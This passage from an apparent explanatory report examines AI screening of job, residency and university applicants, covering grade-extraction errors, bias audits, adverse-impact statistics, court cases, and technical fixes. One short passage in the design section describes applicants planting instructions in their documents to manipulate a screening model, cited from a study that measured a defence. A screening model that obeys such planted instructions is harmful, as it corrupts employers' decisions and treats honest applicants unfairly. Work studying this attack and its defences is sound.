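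The first two reasons are good because they limit how much harm the errors could have done by then. The 10 reports are much weaker evidence. A reviewer can report an error only after noticing it, which usually requires opening the transcript. Applicants couldn't check the extracted grades because they had no access to them. The reviewers who reported errors had found the right grade, as we would expect, but this doesn't show what other reviewers did.

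Thalamus had also promoted the tool as a way to avoid opening the transcript. An earlier version of its methodology listed the analysis of grades "without manual review of a transcript" as the first key feature. On its product page, *Cortex Application Screening*, Thalamus advertises a 50% increase in screening efficiency, which programs would find harder to achieve if faculty checked every grade against the PDF.

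The company did not email applicants about the errors, saying it wanted to avoid "unnecessary panic". Its first post had advised applicants not to contact programs about their transcripts. It later apologized to those who had wanted broader communication, and promised that from the 2027 season, which began in July 2026, applicants and schools could check the extracted grades in a portal. Applicants using the portal would find errors that reviewers miss, because they know their own grades and have the strongest reason to check them.

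Thalamus could find out whether anyone lost an interview by comparing applicants whose grades it displayed incorrectly with similar applicants whose grades were right. It has the list of corrections, and the programs know whom they invited. The comparison should separate errors that lowered a grade from errors that raised one, since their effects could cancel out.

An article in the medical journal *The Laryngoscope* drew wider attention to the errors. Futurism calls it an editorial and quotes it as describing "persistent errors" that could harm applicants and programs. *Medical Schools Using AI to Screen Applicants*, published by GradPilot, a company that sells help with application essays, instead calls it a peer-reviewed audit. The article supports the claim that physicians saw wrong grades, which Thalamus admits, but neither account of it gives an error rate or the number of transcripts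 examined.

Labor Days, an employment-law blog, adds that physicians at a national meeting saw grades change on the screen. Thalamus' chief executive told WIRED that this was a display problem that occurred when users clicked too quickly. That would be a different fault from a misread scan, and more accurate extraction wouldn't fix it.

### Chad Markey's experiment

WIRED's investigation centered on Chad Markey, a student at an Ivy League medical school who applied to 82 residency programs in the same season. He had good grades, strong letters and at least ten published papers, but got a surprising number of rejections. He had also taken three leaves of absence because of ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease that had left him unable to walk for months. His record listed the leaves as "voluntary", although a letter in his application explained the illness.

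Markey suspected that software had penalized the wording. According to Labor Days, he studied the company's patents, used AI coding tools to build his own version of the system, and ran 6,000 synthetic applicants through it. His version scored medically accurate descriptions of a leave far above vague ones such as "personal reasons".

A deployed tool that did this would be a good example of reliance on a surface feature, since it would score the same absence differently depending on what a registrar had called it. But Markey tested his own reconstruction, not Cortex. A patent describes what a company might build, and the parts Markey had to fill in could have produced the difference. Thalamus denies using an algorithm to score or rank any applicant that season.

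Both accounts claim more than this evidence supports. Labor Days writes that the algorithm rejected Markey and that a person would not have. After Markey emailed programs directly, he received ten offers (presumably of interviews) and later secured a place in psychiatry at Columbia, which Futurism treats as proof. These outcomes show that several programs wanted him once they looked closely, but not why they had passed him over. A busy faculty member could have seen "voluntary leave" and moved on, or a program could have filtered applicants by some other rule. Five of the 82 programs told WIRED that they didn't use Cortex, and it is unclear how many of the others did.

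Anyone with access to Cortex could easily test this directly by entering the same application twice, once with "voluntary leave" and once with "medical leave", and checking whether anything on the reviewer's screen changed.

One Cortex feature does interpret applicants' wording, using a language model to check personal statements for signs of interest in an academic career. Thalamus notes that some applicants state this interest outright while others only imply it through their experiences. The model could miss those who only imply it, so this feature warrants the same kind of paired test.

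### Models that learn whom the faculty would choose

Hassan, Ayad and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Compared to Manual Selection of Prospective Surgical Residents*, compared the candidates that AI software picked for residency interviews with those a program director picked. The two agreed on only 7%.

The meaning of this result depends on how many applicants each side chose. If agreement is the number of applicants chosen by both sides divided by the number chosen by at least one, two random selections of 13% of the applicants would have about 7% agreement. The result does suggest that a program would interview very different people if it switched to the software, but it can't show which group would make better surgeons.

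Generative models came closer in a Canadian study. *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence to Aid in Surgery Resident Selection* (Turner, Nyarko and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.44 between rank lists based on file-review scores, and concludes that the technology can't reliably replicate human review. Files that AI had created also had a higher median total score than those of real applicants, 27.51 against 24.46. Their CVs scored about the same, so the advantage came from the other parts of the file. A program that relies on such scores may therefore favor applicants who let AI write those parts.

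Some American medical schools use models trained on their own past decisions. GradPilot summarizes the published evaluations of two of them. New York University's model was trained on 14,555 applications from 2013 to 2017 and the decisions of 99 faculty screeners, and sorts applicants into invite, hold and reject. Its area under the curve was about 0.83 for both "invite" and "reject". For "invite", this means that if we pick one applicant the faculty invited and one they didn't, the model rates the invited one as more likely to be invited about 83% of the time. For "hold", the area under the curve was only 0.62 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

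The university then ran a randomized trial in 2019 with about 3,700 applications. The model and the faculty recommended interviews at rates that did not differ significantly. A trial is unusually strong evidence for this field, but the model and the faculty could recommend applicants at the same rate and still choose entirely different people. The trial also took place three years before ChatGPT, so it can't show how well the model performs on applications written with AI help.

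The second model, at the Zucker School of Medicine in New York, screens the structured sections of each application first. It recommends an interview or a rejection and passes uncertain cases to people, leaving the committee 1,500 to 2,000 of about 5,000 applications a year. It was 88% accurate alone and 96% accurate with human review. According to the evaluation, African American applicants were somewhat less likely to be invited, and making reviewers more consistent doesn't remove systemic bias and may increase it.

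Few studies of AI in residency and fellowship selection have examined fairness. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Residency Application Evaluation* (Sumner, Howell and colleagues, 2025) reviews 12 articles on such selection. Nine mentioned bias, but only three accounted for demographic factors or examined their effect. *AI Transforms Otolaryngology* (Ahmed, Krane and colleagues, 2026), an account of a November 2025 panel at a meeting of ear, nose and throat specialists, reports that most AI systems for residency selection lack external validation and long-term audits for bias.

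### Essays and exam answers

Virginia Tech introduced an AI essay reader in the autumn of 2025 to help sort tens of thousands of undergraduate applications. It expected to send decisions a month earlier than usual, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026). The official in charge of enrollment said the AI doesn't get tired or have bad days and is "consistent".

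Consistency is worth having, because an applicant's chances shouldn't depend on whether a reader is hungry. But consistent scores can still be invalid, as they were for the invented screener that gave everyone 70. To show that its scores are valid, a university would have to test whether they predict something it cares about, such as grades or graduation, and whether they still do so for essays that AI helped to write. The newspaper's account contains no such results and reports no wrongful rejection at Virginia Tech, so the risk there remains untested.

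Texas uses AI to score written answers in its school exams and sends those with low-confidence scores to human graders. People can also request rescoring. The Blaze's *Texas used AI to grade its statewide test* (2026), a critical article from a conservative news site, reports that these requests rose from 2,758 in 2024 to 64,489 in 2026. About 13,300 scores, roughly one in five, went up, and none went down.

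Families pay $50 for a rescore unless the score rises, so they probably ask mainly when a result looks wrong or falls just short. One in five is therefore not the error rate for all students. Because no rescore lowered a score, the figures also give no information about students who scored too high.

The article attributes 58% of the errors to AI and 42% to people, but which made errors more often depends on how many answers each scored. If AI had scored three quarters of the answers in question, human scores would have been wrong about twice as often as AI scores, whereas if it had scored half, AI scores would have been wrong more often. Exam scoring isn't a form of intake, but the Texas figures show how many mistakes can surface once people see their result and can contest it.

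### How the stakes compare with hiring

| | Cost of a wrongful rejection | Can the person appeal? | Can anyone learn the true outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring | Usually one job | Rarely | Rarely, for those rejected |
| Medical residency | An interview, and perhaps a year's delay | Not easily in 2025–26, as applicants couldn't see the extracted grades | Partly, if they train elsewhere |
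| University admission | A place at one university | Depends on the university | Partly, if they study elsewhere |
| Texas school exams | A failing score | Yes, for $50 unless the score rises | Mostly, through rescoring |

Most medical residencies start once a year, so a graduate who gets no place may have to wait for the next season, whereas an accountant whom one employer wrongly rejects can apply to another the next day. Residency applicants also send the same documents to dozens of programs, including an official transcript they can't change. If many of those programs use the same software, one misread grade can hurt an applicant's chances at all of them. Job applicants have the same problem when many employers buy from one vendor, but they can change their résumés between applications.

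Most applicants whom a university or residency program rejects go on to study or train elsewhere, where their exam results and whether they graduate are recorded. Employers usually have no comparable record of the people they reject. A university that tracked its rejected applicants could estimate how many good ones its screener had turned away, though imperfectly, since a student who thrives at one university might have struggled at another. Most of the evidence above instead compares a model's choices with the faculty's, which is easier but doesn't use these later results.

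The balance would be different again in medical triage or asylum decisions. If a classifier puts a patient's urgent message at the bottom of the queue, the harm may come within hours and may be fatal, so a later appeal is no help. But the hospital has a good chance of discovering the error, because the patient may return in a worse condition. A person wrongly refused asylum may be able to appeal before being deported, but once they are deported, the government may never learn whether the danger was real. A triage service can therefore check its classifier against patients' later outcomes, while an asylum authority would depend much more on having a second person read a sample of the files before anyone acts on the decisions.

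## What do bias audits and the law check, and what do they miss?

Bias audits compare how often a screener passes people of different races and sexes. They don't check whether the people it rejects are qualified, or whether its decisions would change if applicants formatted their résumés differently. Most American rules on hiring tools prohibit discriminatory results, require bias audits, or make employers tell applicants about the tool. The European Union's AI Act also covers accuracy and monitoring, but its rules for recruitment don't apply until December 2027.

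### The four-fifths rule

The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, part of the guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts one group at a substantial disadvantage.

Suppose a screener passes 200 of 400 White applicants and 36 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 50% and 36%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.36/0.50, or 0.72.

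A low ratio can also occur by chance, so auditors test the difference between the two rates:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the combined selection rate (236/500, or 47.2%). In the example z is 2.5, which is above 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. With the same rates but a quarter as many applicants, z would be only 1.25, and the low ratio could easily be due to chance. If each group had 20,000 applicants and the rates were 50% and 45%, z would be 10. The difference would almost certainly be real, but the screener would satisfy the four-fifths rule because the ratio would be 0.90.

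Under American discrimination law, adverse impact can prompt an investigation but is not illegal in itself. The employer can then defend the screener by showing that it selects for something the job requires. The question of whether a screener is valid therefore usually comes up only after somebody has found a gap between groups. An employer whose screener wrongly rejects good applicants of every group at the same rate may never have to defend it.

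### New York's Local Law 144

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out the main duties. An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity every year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool, what the tool assesses, and how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

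These duties are to measure, publish and notify. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied, though it has also given potential plaintiffs useful evidence.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters give the score no more weight than any other criterion, and that it needs no audit. Outsiders can't see how recruiters weigh the score, so when an employer posts no audit, they can't tell whether it broke the law or concluded that the law didn't apply. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) is named after this problem.

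Metaxa and colleagues (2025) searched for every public audit from July 2023 to early November 2024 and found only 116. They report great difficulty locating the documents and extracting the data.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 and called the enforcement "ineffective". The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, depends mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test complaints through the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

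DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence and the data used. Both reviews covered only companies that had published something, so neither provides evidence about employers that published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had identified. A low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply, because most test calls were misrouted.

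Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, says that DCWP has a new commissioner from the Federal Trade Commission, more money and staff, and a new research division. It advises companies to list their automated employment tools, though most of the initiatives it describes concern prices and subscriptions.

### Adverse impact position by position

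Even a correctly calculated ratio can hide a problem if the auditor combines different jobs. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two positions.

| | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst | 100 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.60 |
| Sales | 100 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |
| Combined | 200 of 400 | 180 of 400 | 0.90 |

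The combined ratio looks fine, but a Black applicant for the analyst job gets no benefit from the high selection rate in sales.

Bommasani and colleagues found this pattern in the pymetrics records described at the start. Across all applications, the vendor's models recommended 58.3% of those from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the rates for Black and White applicants, is 0.90, which is above 0.8. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published similar combined results and reported no cause for concern.

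Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 met both conditions. Because they had run so many tests, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. That left 82 positions (10.6% of the 772), of which about four would be false alarms.

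These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have passed. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and the shortfall was 29,320 applications. Differences between men and women were much rarer, with adverse impact against women in 1.75% of positions.

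Nobody measured which applicants were qualified, so the shortfall doesn't show how many were wrongly rejected. The extent of adverse impact is also uncertain, since about 60% of applicants didn't report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures are too low, partly because they had to leave out positions with too little data.

The company said it adjusted each model to avoid adverse impact, and outside researchers it funded confirmed this for seven models. Distribution shift could explain the gaps, since a model balanced on one set of people may treat groups differently when a position's actual applicants are a different mix. Bommasani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

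New York's official guidance doesn't require the more detailed analysis. In its example, a vendor gives an auditor historical data from many employers, and all of the data appears to be merged. An employer could then publish a good ratio based mostly on other companies' applicants and jobs. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors measure each position separately.

### Rejected by every employer

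The same records show what can happen when many employers buy from one vendor, a case of algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. If three employers each reject 40% of applicants independently, someone who applies to all three has a 6.4% chance of being rejected by all of them (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If all three use the same model with the same cutoff, the chance is 40%.

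Bommasani and colleagues used unrelated decisions as their baseline. For positions with selection rates s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₖ, the chance of rejection from every one is

(1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₖ)

They compared this baseline with how often the models rejected the same person from every position they applied to. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four, and among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4% from all ten. If every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the baseline would be about 3% for four positions and 0.02% for ten. The researchers instead calculated the baseline from each position's actual rejection rate, and the observed share was higher for every number of applications.

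The 4% who got no recommendation amount to about 21 people, because only 522 applicants applied to exactly ten positions. More than 84% of applicants applied to just one.

The excess over the baseline doesn't prove that the shared vendor caused these rejections, because differences in applicants' strength can also produce an excess. Suppose half of the applicants are weak, and independent employers each reject weak applicants 60% of the time and strong ones 20% of the time. The average rejection rate is again 40%, but about 11% of people who apply to three employers are rejected by all three, compared with the 6.4% baseline.

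To check the baseline, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment by Kline and colleagues, who sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants who got no callbacks closely matched the baseline. However, Kline and colleagues had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, so there were no clearly weak applicants for every employer to reject. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from the effect of real differences in ability. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality.

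There are still good reasons to think the vendor contributed. It reused each person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could affect every application in that period. Employers also shared 42 of its models, so an applicant to two employers using the same model would get the same score from both.

The researchers also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people with usable results, but people can't apply for every job. When the researchers simulated applications to positions that similar applicants had chosen, a person needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 under the baseline.

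### From games to résumés

The pymetrics models scored games, so neither the 10.6% nor the 4% is an estimate for text screeners. Applicants can rewrite a résumé between applications but couldn't replay the games for almost a year, so résumé screeners may give the same person more varied results.

On the other hand, employers that prompt the same language model share its preferences, even if they buy from different vendors. Bommasani and colleagues point out that models from different companies can reject the same people, especially if the models share training data or a base model. The earlier finding that several language models mostly preferred the same polished summaries suggests this could happen with résumés. Monoculture also means that a shift affects many employers at once. If a vendor's new parser drops the skills column, every client that uses it starts rejecting the same people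 on the same day.

The problem with combined ratios comes from the arithmetic, so it applies to any kind of screener, whatever its input.

### When a ratio of 1.0 hides bad decisions

An impact ratio doesn't measure validity or stability. Measuring those requires the tests on edited and matched résumés described earlier. Suppose two groups each have 500 applicants, 100 of them qualified. A parser update then scrambles résumés that use a template popular in Group B. The screener still passes 120 people from that group, so the group's selection rate is unchanged, but it now picks them at random.

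| | Qualified passed (of 100) | Unqualified passed (of 400) | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 80 | 40 | 24% |
| Group B before the update | 80 | 40 | 24% |
| Group B after the update | 24 | 96 | 24% |

The impact ratio is 1.0 both before and after the update, although wrongful rejections in Group B rise from 20 to 76.

A low impact ratio doesn't prove that a screener makes mistakes. If 30% of one group's applicants and 20% of another's are qualified, a perfect screener has an impact ratio of 0.67. To interpret a ratio, an auditor needs evidence about who was qualified, and Local Law 144 doesn't require any.

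Ratios also go out of date. The city lets an employer use a tool audited within the previous year, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). A provider can replace the underlying model several times in a year, and each new version may be much stricter or more lenient than the one the auditor tested.

A stricter cutoff can change the ratio of two groups' pass rates even if the model and the applicants stay the same. Suppose scores follow a bell curve in both groups, and one group's average is 0.2 standard deviations below the other's. At a cutoff that half of the higher-scoring group passes, the ratio is 0.84. If applications surge and the employer raises the cutoff until only 10% of that group passes, the ratio falls to 0.69. For tools that produce scores, New York City's rules have auditors compare the share of each group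 that scores above the median. An employer that interviews only the top few percent could therefore publish a ratio above 0.8 while the ratio for its shortlist is well below that.

### Rules that cover accuracy and monitoring

The EU's AI Act classifies as high-risk any system that filters job applications or evaluates candidates. The duties for such systems begin on December 2, 2027. Bommasani and colleagues give the earlier date of August 2, 2026, which an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has since postponed.

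From then on, a company that supplies a screener in the EU must make sure the screener is appropriately accurate and performs consistently throughout its life. The company must state the screener's accuracy measures in the instructions and keep monitoring the system after selling it. Employers must monitor the system in use and, if they control the input data, make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An employer whose new parser drops half of a résumé could breach that duty even if the parser affects all groups equally.

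The Act doesn't set a maximum rate of wrongful rejection or specify how to measure that rate when nobody knows how rejected applicants would have done. A vendor might report how often its screener agrees with past recruiters, but regulators could learn little from that about the people those recruiters wrongly turned down. The rules' effectiveness will depend on what evidence regulators accept.

California's civil-rights regulations have explicitly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. They require employers to keep the related records for four years and let courts consider whether an employer tested for bias. Outside discrimination cases, an auditor could use these records to rescore old applications. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the state's requirements for employers as increasingly complex.

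Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not they intended it. The law also bans using zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups and requires employers to give notice that they use AI. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), the details of that notice depended on rules still in draft in June.

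Colorado's new law on automated decisions would do more for an individual applicant. *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026), a November survey by the law firm Sheppard, explains that the law replaces the state's earlier AI Act. An employer must tell applicants beforehand that it uses an automated decision tool, and must explain an adverse decision in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can then ask to correct the personal data behind the decision and to have a person reconsider it.

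If a faulty parser dropped an applicant's degree, the applicant could get the error fixed this way, whatever group they belonged to. But the employer would learn of the error only if the applicant made a request, and a vague explanation might give the applicant no reason to make one. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but a federal court has put enforcement on hold while it considers a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI. The court must rule on xAI's request for an injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules.

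### The federal retreat

Federal policy moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. He told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, in which a practice harms one group disproportionately even if nobody intended it. The four-fifths rule helps identify such harm. Applicants can still sue because the order didn't repeal Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. But they have less reason to expect a federal agency to investigate, which makes state laws such as Illinois's more important.

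The White House also wants Congress to override state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome. Its March 2026 framework for doing this has no legal force. A draft bill released in June would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, but they could still regulate the use of AI models in employment. Sheppard expects state hiring laws would probably survive the bill in that form.

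### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and alleges that its screening tools disadvantage applicants by race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, according to the Financial Express article "Job application rejected at 1:30 AM". The timing suggests that nobody had just read his application, but it isn't evidence of a learned model, because a simple rule set by the employer could have sent the rejection.

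No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday might be liable as the employers' agent. Mondaq's *AI Hiring Under Fire* says she held that Workday was an agent, but at that stage she was deciding only whether the allegation was plausible. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 nationwide to join the age claim.

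In the latest reported ruling, on June 22, 2026, Lin rejected most of Workday's request to dismiss the amended complaint. She allowed claims under California's discrimination law and the federal disability law to proceed, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The California claims include people who live outside the state and applied for jobs outside it. The plaintiffs say Workday built and ran the tools in California, which the court found sufficient for now, according to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

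The plaintiffs also allege that the software uses proxies such as employment gaps, which could penalize people who have been ill. If the case reaches the evidence stage, it could show whether a model learned to penalize gaps or employers set that rule themselves.

Workday calls the claims false. Its spokesperson says in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* that customers control their own hiring and that the technology "looks only at job qualifications". But even if the software never receives an applicant's race, it could still discriminate by race, because other information can stand in for race, as the experiment with online biographies showed for gender.

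### Kistler v. Eightfold

Two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the hiring-software company Eightfold in a California state court on January 20, 2026. They allege that Eightfold collected data about applicants from outside sources, scored the applicants from 0 to 5, and gave the scores to employers, who often discarded low-scoring applicants before anyone read their applications. They don't claim that Eightfold's model is biased.

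The plaintiffs argue that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that covers credit bureaus and background checks. If so, applicants would be entitled to know about the reports, see them and dispute mistakes. The complaint also relies on a similar California law. Eightfold denies the allegations and says its platform uses data that candidates chose to share or that its customers provided.

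No court appears to have ruled yet on whether these laws apply. According to National Law Review's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* (2026), one of the main open questions is whether Eightfold assembles information "for the purpose of providing consumer reports to third parties", which is a condition for the federal law to apply. If the plaintiffs win, applicants across the country could challenge wrong data in a screener's file without proving discrimination. They might still be unable to challenge a bad judgment based on correct data.

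### The vendors' and employers' case

Vendors argue that these laws put responsibility on the wrong company. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, an opinion article, compares Eightfold to a maker of database software, which doesn't become a credit bureau just because its customers store personal data. It argues that legislators, not courts, should decide how to regulate such tools. The comparison is weaker for a product that also scores people, and the article accepts that courts should ask who gathered and analysed the information. Employers, however, worry that they could be liable for a model they can't inspect.

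Critics also complain that the rules are unclear and differ from state to state. At Colorado's hearing in October 2026, participants asked when a tool "materially influences" a decision, what counts as meaningful human review, and whether businesses would have enough time to comply. New York's experience supports their concern about vague definitions, though the vagueness there mostly helped employers avoid the law.

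Employers can also fairly object that a low impact ratio may reflect differences between applicants rather than a fault in the screener. The best answer to a low ratio is evidence that the screener picks people who can do the job, so this objection is a reason to test validity in addition to measuring the ratio.

The vendor pymetrics voluntarily gave researchers its data and now has a public finding of adverse impact against it, while competitors that shared nothing have no such finding. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their study may therefore discourage other vendors from cooperating. They suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the EU already does for very large online platforms.

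## Which design changes reduce wrongful rejections?

The clearest evidence that a design change can reduce wrongful rejections comes from a small simulation in which the employer used a language model to rewrite every résumé and scored both versions. Most other safeguards limit something else, such as the gap between groups' pass rates or the share of unqualified people on the shortlist, and may not reduce the number of qualified people rejected.

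### Scoring facts instead of prose

An employer can keep polished prose from giving applicants an advantage by reducing each application to fixed fields, such as licences held and years spent preparing annual accounts, and then applying an explicit rule to those fields. In the earlier example of eight accountants, "ran year-end close" and "took company books through audit" would both count as preparing annual accounts, while "results-driven" would have no field. When the job changes, the employer can edit the rule without retraining a model.

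Applicants can fill in the fields themselves, or a model can extract them from a résumé, but neither approach removes style completely. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier system that extracts five components, including the applicant's self-evaluation. They also note that most Japanese companies require a standard template, which typically includes about four open-ended questions.

The method works only if the extraction is accurate. Models can overlook missing qualifications, as in the earlier checklist test, and Cortex misread grades from scanned transcripts. If a parser fails to extract an applicant's licence, a strict rule will reject that person every time. It is safer to treat an empty field as unknown and ask the applicant. Fixed rules can also exclude good applicants with unusual careers, as filters for employment gaps do.

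Applicants can also plant instructions to the model in their documents. Roy and colleagues found that separating the applicant's text from the employer's instructions cut compliance with the planted instructions from about 96% to below 6%.

### Rewriting every résumé

An employer could instead keep the prose but give every applicant the same writing help. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the employer rewrite each résumé with its own language model, score both versions, and keep the higher score. The method includes the original because rewriting lowered some résumés' scores.

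Suppose an applicant's own résumé scores below the cutoff. A version written with the applicant's AI tool would pass with probability a, and one written by the employer's model would pass with probability h. If the two results are independent, the applicant's chance of passing is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − h)

If a and h are both 50%, the chance of passing rises from 50% to 75% for an applicant with an AI tool, and from zero to 50% for an equally qualified applicant without one. The gap between them falls from 50 percentage points to 25.

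Cohen and colleagues tested this with 520 résumés, half from designers and half from project managers. They counted applicants as qualified if their occupation matched the job. A random half of the applicants could use GPT-4o, and the other half had a weaker model or none. The employer also used GPT-4o and set a cutoff meant to reject nearly all unqualified applicants. The table shows recall, the share of qualified applicants who were accepted.

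| AI available to the other half | Project manager job, before and after | Designer job, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11%, 14% | 22%, 38% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9%, 11% | 26%, 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12%, 13% | 33%, 36% |

Recall rose in every case, but most of the qualified applicants still failed. The largest gain was for the designer job when half of the applicants had no AI, where the recall gap between applicants with and without AI shrank from 27 points to 1. The scorer measured only how similar the words in a résumé and posting were, so an LLM screener could give quite different results. The task was also to tell designers from project managers, which is easier than finding the best designer.

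The theory also assumes the employer can keep the same cutoff. If rewriting lifts unqualified applicants above it, the employer has to raise the cutoff and may lose the benefit. The method needs an extra rewrite and score for each application, and the rewriting model may invent facts. Cohen and colleagues told it not to, but they checked only a sample of the results.

### Training against shortcuts

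Developers can make surface features less useful to a classifier by training it on counterfactually augmented data. To create this data, they copy each training example, change the surface feature and keep the label. In the accountant example, they would add "results-driven" to copies of résumés that lack it and remove it from copies of those that have it. The phrase then appears equally often among hired and rejected applicants, so the classifier has to use other features.

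This method made the reward models described earlier agree with people more often, but most of the disagreement remained. The developer also has to know which feature to change and be able to change it without altering the applicant's qualifications.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) starts from known groups of applicants instead of known features. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, while group DRO minimizes the error of whichever group the model serves worst:

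minimize over models: the largest of L₁, L₂, …

where L₁ is the average loss for group 1, and so on.

Suppose 5% of past applicants were veterans. Model A makes errors on 10% of civilians and 50% of veterans, and Model B on 13% of civilians and 20% of veterans. Ordinary training selects Model A, which has an average error of 12.0%, compared with 13.4% for Model B. Group DRO selects Model B. If veterans then become 20% of applicants, Model A's average error rises to 18.0% and Model B's only to 14.4%.

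Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO in 2020 on one language task and two image tasks. It raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 10 to 40 percentage points, but only with stronger measures than usual against overfitting. The developer has to name the groups in advance, so the method doesn't protect groups that are harmed only by a later change, such as a new résumé parser. It also can't correct bad labels. If the employer wrongly rejected veterans in the past, training with group DRO will make the model reproduce those decisions more accurately.

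### Editing a model's internal representations

An employer that only prompts a language model can't retrain it, but if the model is open, the employer can change the calculations inside it. Karvonen and Marks (2025, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*) used this approach to reduce race and gender bias.

Instructions not to discriminate are unreliable. In one study, they nearly eliminated the gaps in interview rates between otherwise identical résumés when the prompts were simple. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, brought back gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female candidates. The applicants had not changed, so an employer can cause this kind of failure by editing its own prompt.

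A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for texts that signalled different races or genders, and used the difference to find a direction u associated with each trait. They then changed each activation v to

v − (v·u − b)u

where v·u measures how far v points in direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups' averages along u are 2 and 4, for example, the edit sets every résumé's value to 3. The model can then no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

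The edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. Karvonen and Marks had found the directions in artificial text, but the edit also worked on real résumés, including some where only a college affiliation indicated race. This is good evidence that it works on inputs unlike those used to develop it. However, the edit lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

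The study measured gaps between groups, not whether the models chose qualified people, so it doesn't show that wrongful rejections fell overall. It compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, and its prompts generally lacked detailed job descriptions. A developer could try to remove a direction for polished writing in the same way, but would risk also removing evidence of ability that occurs with it.

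### Sending uncertain cases to people

A screener can abstain and leave the decision to a recruiter when an application is close to the cutoff. In tests by Castleman and colleagues, models similarly abstained by declining to choose between two résumés.

In the running example, the cutoff is 1.28 and 800 of the 1,000 qualified applicants pass. If recruiters also read every application that scores between 0.78 and 1.28, they read about 1,170 more applications and can find another 110 qualified people. After the writing tool in Case B raises unqualified applicants' scores, recruiters have to read about 1,890 applications in that range to find the same 110.

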